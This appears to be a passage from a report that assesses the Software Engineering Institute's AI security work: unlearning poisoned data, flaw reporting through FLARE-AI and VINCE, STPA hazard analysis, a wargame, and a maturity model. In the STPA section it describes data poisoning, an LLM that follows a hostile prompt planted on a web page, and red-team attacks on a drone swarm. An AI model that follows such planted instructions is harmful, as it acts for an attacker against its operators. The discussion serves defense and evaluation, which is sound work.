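Machine unlearning is one possible way to patch a model. Its methods try to remove the influence of particular training data without retraining the whole model, ideally so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on them. Researchers developed these methods largely for privacy, so that a company could honor a request to delete someone's records, but they might also remove the influence of poisoned examples.

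It is difficult to know whether unlearning has worked. *Gone but Not Forgotten* (Grimes, Abidi and colleagues, 2024), a paper by SEI researchers, identifies three key shortcomings in how the field evaluates unlearning and proposes an alternative method for each. The researchers used these methods to test leading algorithms on several image datasets, and they present the results as a more detailed picture of the state of the field.

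A privacy test could mislead if it reports only an attacker's overall success rate. Suppose a company removes 1,000 people's records from a model, and an attacker then guesses whether each record was in the original training data. The guesses are right half the time for 980 people and always right for the other 20. The overall success rate is 51 percent, which looks safe because it is close to chance, yet those 20 people have no protection. An attacker who kept a copy of the old model might do better by comparing it with the new one, because the differences can point to what the company removed.

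The problem persists with LLMs. Feng, Xu and colleagues found in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive* that some tests add substantial new information to the model during testing, which can hide how well the unlearning worked. This gives buyers reason to be cautious about a vendor's assurance that a model has unlearned something.

In *Protecting AI Systems Against Data Poisoning*, a June 2026 episode from the Software Engineering Institute, the institute's AI security researchers Julie Lawler and James Cunningham discuss poisoned data. According to the episode's description, poisoning is difficult to remedy once an attacker has succeeded, and unlearning and retraining are not always viable or effective. Both depend on knowing which data are bad. If 1,000 poisoned pictures are among a million, retraining on the same million reproduces the fault, and an unlearning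 method cannot remove pictures that nobody has identified.

The episode therefore emphasized prevention, particularly chain-of-custody controls, which record where data came from, who handled them and what changed along the way. These controls are a sensible precaution for data that pass through several contractors. They would not help much if the data were already bad at the source, because even a perfect record can show only that nobody has altered the data since.

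### FLARE-AI and the Coordination Center

Flaws in AI models have become easier to report, though the models remain difficult to repair. A 2024 workshop on outside evaluation of AI, where McIlvenny spoke, ended with a call for standard flaw reports. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) recommended that every provider open a proper reporting channel and accept anonymous reports, because many companies offered only an email address. On July 1, 2026, a group with members from several universities and companies released FLARE-AI (Flaw Reporting for AI), a free online tool.

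The reporter first answers whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. FLARE-AI uses the last question to stop people from submitting images that are illegal even to possess, and directs them to the proper authorities. The other two answers determine which further fields appear. The form has up to 30 fields, six of them compulsory. Longpre and colleagues counted 13 compulsory fields on CERT/CC's own form. FLARE-AI then produces a report in a standard format that other software can read. The reporter can just download it or choose organizations to receive it.

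One possible recipient is VINCE, through a connection Strom built. Specialists from CERT/CC and AISIRT review what arrives and, if warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected developers, vendors and integrators. They can then issue CVE identifiers and vulnerability notes. In Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, McIlvenny said the link would allow "cross-platform examination", since someone who spots a problem in one model seldom checks whether others share it.

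The short form probably moves some of the work from the reporter to the reviewer. A report with six answers may lack details that CERT/CC normally requires, and FLARE-AI accepts every kind of flaw, including many that are not security vulnerabilities. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that some recipients will need to ask follow-up questions. They consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations, two of them from CERT/CC, and had security researchers file reports on real flaws with early versions. This improved the form's wording and fields. They leave it to future research to determine whether the tool leads to more reports or faster fixes.

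FLARE-AI was still a demonstration when it was released. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) wrote in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that it delivered reports to only a few organizations that had agreed to take them. There is no public count of the AI flaws that have reached AISIRT through FLARE-AI, or of the notes that followed.

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which had sponsored VINCE, launched a successor called VINCE-NT on September 17, 2026. CISA hosts and manages the new platform itself (French, 2026, *New CISA-hosted VINCE-NT system revealed for coordinated vulnerability disclosure*). It is moving its active cases there and leaving inactive ones on the old platform (Poireault, 2026, *CISA Upgrades Vulnerability Reporting Platform with More Automation*). CERT/CC told users in a launch notice that they could still contact it and use the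 old VINCE, but that all reports to CISA would have to go through VINCE-NT after November 17. Under that rule, an AI flaw sent from FLARE-AI only to VINCE would reach the SEI's specialists but would not count as a report to CISA.

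## Advice for defense programs and what is known of its reach

The SEI publishes a good deal of advice for the people who buy, test and run defense systems, who have to decide, before anyone has found a flaw, whether a system is safe enough to use. Much of its recent advice concerns System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method for finding hazards in how the parts of a system control one another.

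### Finding hazards with STPA

STPA comes from outside the SEI. Nancy Leveson and John Thomas of MIT wrote its handbook in 2018. David Schulker, Matthew Walsh and Emil Mathew introduced the method on the SEI Blog in 2025 in "My AI System Works…But Is It Safe to Use?". The SEI promoted the post by calling STPA "uniquely suitable" for complex AI systems.

Engineers designed older techniques to prevent accidents in which a component fails. The *STPA Primer* explains that STPA also covers accidents in which every component works as designed but the components interact badly. The description of *What Could Possibly Go Wrong*, an October 2025 Software Engineering Institute podcast episode with Schulker and Walsh, gives the example of an LLM that an organization runs on its own servers. The LLM can still be vulnerable to a hostile prompt that someone has left on the internet for the system's search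 engine to find. Both components work as designed in this case, because the search engine finds a page and the LLM follows the instructions on it.

Schulker (2024), in *Using System Theoretic Process Analysis to Advance Safety in LLM-enabled Software Systems*, applied the method to a system that answers questions about military planning orders. A single order can run to more than 100 pages, so such a system might save staff a lot of time. The analysis goes through five steps:

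1. **Losses.** The analyst lists what must not happen. Here, it is a planning decision based on faulty information.
2. **Hazards.** These are states of the system that could lead to a loss, such as returning a wrong answer.
3. **Control structure.** The analyst draws a diagram of who or what directs each part and what information comes back. In this system, an embedding model turns the planner's question into numbers, a retrieval agent finds matching passages, and an LLM writes an answer from them. The planner is supposed to check it.
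4. **Unsafe control actions.** For each action, the analyst asks whether a hazard could arise if it is missing, if it happens at all, if it comes at the wrong time, or if it lasts too long or not long enough. Schulker listed 17, including a retrieval agent that misses relevant records, an LLM that answers too late and a human who does not oversee the output.
5. **Loss scenarios.** The analyst works out why an unsafe action might occur. Suppose headquarters amends an order at noon and nobody loads the amendment. The retrieval agent finds the morning's passage, the LLM summarizes it correctly, and the planner sends fuel to the wrong bridge.

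The analyst then looks for constraints that would prevent these scenarios. Schulker's examples were data curation, automated testing and a set retraining interval. In the invented bridge case, the system could withhold answers until a pending amendment was loaded.

An accuracy test could easily miss that problem. If a tester wrote 200 questions about the morning's order and checked the answers against the same order, the system might get all 200 right. Schulker also compared his 17 unsafe actions with the types of metrics then available for LLMs. Some had no bearing on the losses he wanted to prevent, and he found no help in the research literature for measuring security risks, such as an LLM revealing information it should not share. Security testing of LLMs has advanced since January 2024, but the comparison is still worth making because it can save a program office from paying for tests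 that are irrelevant to its worst outcomes.

In *Applications of CAST to Understand and Mitigate Risks in AI Systems*, Walsh and Schulker (2025) used a companion method, which investigators apply after a loss, to examine a real case in which an accurate model misjudged medical need. Health systems had used the model to choose patients for a program of extra care. Its developers trained it on insurance claims to predict future costs, as a stand-in for medical need. Patients above the 97th percentile were admitted automatically, and those above the 55th were referred for evaluation. Black patients in the program were significantly sicker than white patients with the same score, because some groups use fewer medical services than they need.

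Suppose two patients are equally ill, but one has trouble getting appointments, so that patient's care will cost $5,000 next year while the other's will cost $10,000. A model that predicts both costs to the dollar will still rank the first patient well below the second. Testing it on more claims would only confirm that it predicts costs well.

Walsh and Schulker traced the error through everyone who had some control over the outcome. The engineers chose the wrong thing to predict, the administrators approved the model, and the doctors trusted it. None of them got feedback on how the model performed in use. Walsh and Schulker recommended predicting something closer to need, such as the number of active chronic conditions, and publishing anonymized results. They also suggested giving doctors more say in the decision, but warned that doctors might share the model's bias. The case is a good argument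 against relying on accuracy alone, but it is weaker evidence for the method, because a retrospective study had already found the disparity and the analysts knew what they had to explain.

In the same presentation, Walsh and Schulker sorted 100 incidents from a public database into seven kinds of loss and 14 hazards. Injury, death and damage to property were the most common losses. Walsh and Schulker concluded that the losses and hazards were not specific to AI, although the unsafe actions behind them might be. If they are right, a program office can start from the losses its safety engineers already worry about. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon also adapted STPA to AI in *From Silos to Systems* (2024), and argued that studying the training data or the model in isolation overlooks hazards that come from interactions.

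STPA does not give the probability of any scenario. One of Schulker's 17 unsafe actions might happen every day and another never, so a program with money to fix only three needs another way to choose. *Hazard Analysis for RAG-LLM Systems* (Charnetzki and Pomales, 2025) adds ratings to address this, using a fictional intelligence analysis system as its example. Charnetzki and Pomales work at MITRE, a nonprofit that also runs research centers for the government. Experts rate the technical risk of each hazard scenario, and users rate its effect on the mission. A poor answer that nobody notices scored "high" on both. The ratings help testers decide where to start, but they are judgments and do not measure how often anything goes wrong.

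### Trials of the method

In *Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems*, Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham (2026) tried out a security version of STPA in a wargame. A Blue team used it to anticipate attacks on a swarm of surveillance drones supervised by one person, and to choose defenses. A Red team with incomplete knowledge of the system used a modified version to plan attacks. Both teams listed the same four losses, but Blue put loss of life first and Red put loss of sensitive information first.

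Red came up with 21 attacks, 20 of them relevant. Blue had anticipated 10 and missed 11. Three attacks succeeded, seven partly succeeded and 11 failed. Walsh and colleagues, who deserve credit for publishing the misses, concluded that the method enables defenders to anticipate attacks, though Blue anticipated slightly less than half of them. They reported no comparison with a Blue team that used another method, so it is hard to say whether 10 out of 21 is good. They could not settle the outcome of at least one attack without practical testing. The exercise is therefore more useful for identifying which defenses need testing than for judging how well STPA works.

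The best evidence from a real defense system comes from the Air Force and does not involve the SEI. In July 2023 the 40th Flight Test Squadron flew an XQ-58A, a large uncrewed aircraft, under the control of neural networks that had learned to fly in simulation. *STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft* (Bowers and Thomas, 2024) describes how the squadron used STPA before the flight. The team treated the AI as a black box that could do anything at any time, and asked whether the safety mechanisms around it could handle that.

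They found several gaps. The aircraft's software limited the size of each command from the AI but would not stop unsafe combinations of commands, or a series of commands that made the aircraft swing more and more widely. The remote pilot also had no direct indication of whether the AI was in control, because "autonomy mode" could be on when the AI was not in control. A higher accuracy score for the neural network would have fixed neither problem. The team could reduce some risks by changing the test procedures, but the design was already fixed, so Bowers and Thomas recommended using STPA earlier. They also said STPA need not be the only method, a more modest claim than "uniquely suitable".

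The work took three sessions of four, five and two days, including training. A program that skimps on this may get very little out of STPA. Thomas and Young (2026), in *Quality Control for Real-World STPA*, audited a multi-year government effort to apply the method to an important information system. They scored it on 70 items from an industry standard:

| Score | Items |
|---|---|
| 0 (not addressed) | 57 |
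| 1 (partially addressed) | 10 |
| 2 (mostly addressed) | 1 |
| 3 (fully addressed) | 0 |
| Not applicable | 2 |

The engineers were talented and used the right terms, but they had no formal training in STPA, no experienced facilitator and no plan for carrying it out. The comparison is a little unfair, since the standard appeared only in March 2025. The auditors also had reason to blame the execution rather than the method, since Thomas helped to develop STPA and Young created its security version.

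Thomas and Young recommend two to five days of teaching, then a first project with a facilitator. The SEI's 36-minute podcast episode on STPA may persuade a program manager to try the method, but a team that went straight from the episode to an analysis could well repeat the failed project.

### The AI Adoption Maturity Model

The SEI often presents the same work in several forms. In April it taught STPA again, in a webcast for people who design, test and operate AI systems (Software Engineering Institute, 2026). Its AI Adoption Maturity Model has appeared in even more forms. A maturity model rates how well an organization does something, and the SEI made its name partly with one for software development. Ipek Ozkaya and colleagues introduced the idea for AI in a 2025 blog post, and a preliminary report followed. In March 2026 Ozkaya discussed the model with Matthew Butkovic of the CERT Division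 in the Software Engineering Institute's *Maturing AI Adoption*. The SEI and the consulting firm Accenture released the full framework in June.

According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU's Software Engineering Institute and Accenture Release New Framework*, the model has eight dimensions: strategy, staff and culture, workflow redesign, risk governance, data, engineering, operations and the wider ecosystem. An organization's abilities in these areas place it at one of five levels: exploratory, implemented, aligned, scaled or future-ready.

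The team interviewed more than two dozen executives and surveyed nearly 600 practitioners. It also reviewed more than 100 existing efforts to measure AI maturity, three dozen of them in depth, and tried the model out with several Fortune 500 companies. This research probably gives a fair picture of what organizations find difficult, but it does not show that a company at the "scaled" level gets more from AI than one at "implemented". Testing that would require rating a group of companies and comparing their results a year or two later.

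The university's announcement cites a figure that 95 percent of companies report little or no return from their AI efforts. If this is right, a good maturity model should help identify the other 5 percent, but the announcement includes no test of whether this one does. It quotes a manager at a Bosch subsidiary, who said that the assessment "validated that we were progressing in the right direction", though a participant's satisfaction with a good mark is weak evidence that the mark is correct. Accenture also has a commercial interest, since it sells advice on adopting AI.

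The Software Engineering Institute has since called the model "evidence-backed" and "field-tested" while promoting a webcast. Both terms are defensible if they refer to the survey and the pilots. The university says that the model supports the needs of defense, but it names no defense organization among the pilots. A military program office buys and hires under different rules from a large company, so a trial in a program office would be more useful to the SEI's sponsor than another corporate pilot.

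### Buying AI and deciding how far to trust it

The SEI's advice on acquisition draws more on experience than on surveys. Paige Rishel, Carol Smith, Brigid O'Hearn and Rita Creel wrote a blog post about a workshop where practitioners discussed buying AI for national security. The post covers the difficulty of telling AI systems apart, when to use AI, and how to match a tool to the mission. Deciding whether to use AI should come first. A supply office that wants a warning when stocks fall below 100 units needs only a line of ordinary code, which costs less than a trained model and is far easier to test.

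Smith and O'Hearn returned to the subject in January 2026, in the Software Engineering Institute's *AI for the Warfighter*. The department had released a strategy in November 2025 to cut bureaucracy and buy technology faster. The SEI responded that getting AI to troops requires "disciplined AI Engineering". This is reasonable, though it is also what one would expect from an institute that promotes AI engineering. Dropping a test of how a system behaves in snow is riskier than dropping a duplicate approval, which a program can do without much risk.

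O'Hearn has worked on the buyer's side. She spent 20 years as a department civilian and was the first chief software officer of the F-35 fighter program office, according to her biography in a paper she and Smith contributed to a 2026 acquisition symposium. That experience makes her advice worth hearing, but a program manager can't tell from it how much time or money the advice would save.

For testers, the SEI runs the Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation. Trust is calibrated when people rely on a system as much as its performance justifies. Suppose a system for recognizing vehicles is right 95 percent of the time by day and 60 percent at night. An operator who accepts nearly all its answers day and night trusts it about the right amount by day and far too much at night. Testers could find the drop in accuracy by testing the system alone, but they would have to watch operators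 at work to find the misplaced trust.

An October 2023 podcast episode covered the center's work on trustworthiness, and a guidebook for testers of autonomous weapons followed in April 2025. A guidebook suits testers better than a podcast because they can consult it while planning a trial. Outside the SEI, Charnetzki and Pomales also address the subject by including users who rely on a system too much or too little among their six main hazard scenarios. They recommend user testing to detect this problem.

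### Evidence of use

There are no known public figures for how many people read the SEI's AI posts, listen to its episodes or attend the Research Review. Even good figures would measure only the size of the audience. If 5,000 people downloaded the STPA episode, 500 of them might be program managers, or none, and the count would not show whether any of them had analyzed a system.

Officials have taken part in some of this work. The Air Force Research Laboratory's chief information officer gave the keynote at the 2024 Research Review. Katherine Maffey of the Army's AI Integration Center co-wrote a blog post on Machine Learning Test and Evaluation (MLTE), a process and tool for testing machine-learning systems. Maffey's part is better evidence of interest from a possible user, because writing about a tool requires more involvement than giving a speech, but it does not show that an Army program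 relies on MLTE.

The clearest sign of outside use of the SEI's STPA work is a citation by Charnetzki and Pomales, whose work supports the Pentagon office for developmental testing. They cite Schulker's 2024 talk when they introduce the method, then build six scenarios of their own from other literature about generative AI and say that they will continue to pilot the approach. The talk therefore reached people who advise the department's testers. But Schulker gave it at a workshop of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, so the citation is no evidence of the reach of the blog, the podcast or the Research Review.

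The SEI also cannot take credit for every defense team that uses STPA. The Air Force squadron worked with MIT. Crombie (2025) presented the method's steps in slides that the Aerospace Corporation, another research center for the government, had cleared for release in 2023. DSIAC's webinar on certifying Army AI software, *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI based Mission Software Applications* (2024), also recommended STPA, more than a year before the SEI's podcast episode on it. The SEI was probably helping to spread a method whose use in defense was already growing.

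The SEI's strongest claim of influence concerns software in general. Its *Our Research* describes the institute's work as "critical" to a 2020 department instruction that created a separate route for buying software. The SEI had worked with the department on a study and on pilot programs from 2019. This is the SEI's own account, but it is plausible, and it suggests that the institute has more influence when it works directly with officials than when it publishes for them. Its AI staff have also worked directly with officials, for example with the Air Force department's data and AI office on a strategy for finding hidden talent in its workforce.

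No defense program is publicly known to have adopted AIR, the maturity model or the trust guidebook, though some may have, since programs do not always announce which methods they use. Outsiders have good reason to believe that the SEI's advice reaches some defense specialists, but little basis for estimating how often those specialists act on it.

The SEI's independence is a separate problem, because the department pays for much of the research and is also the main customer for the advice. Some of the podcast's interviewers are also close to the work they ask about. Thomas Scanlon, who interviewed Schulker and Walsh about STPA, leads the CERT Data Science program, which is named on their slides. Eileen Wrubel, who interviewed Smith and O'Hearn, directs the SEI's own work on acquisition policy. Ozkaya talked to an outside interviewer in SD Times' *The AI Adoption Maturity Model*, a trade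 podcast, but the conversation was friendly and was not a test of the model.

Public release lets outsiders check the work. Anyone can count the attacks that Blue missed in the wargame and disagree with the team's conclusion. Outside publication adds readers who do not work for the SEI. Davison, Walsh and Lau presented STPA to a professional society of systems engineers in *Ensuring Safety in AI/LLM Systems for Open-Source Intelligence*, and Walsh and Schulker have presented their work to the STPA community around MIT. The STPA community can spot a badly done analysis, but its members are less likely to doubt the method itself. Neither release nor publication reveals results that stay private, so if a defense program found that AIR gave wrong answers, the public might never hear of it.
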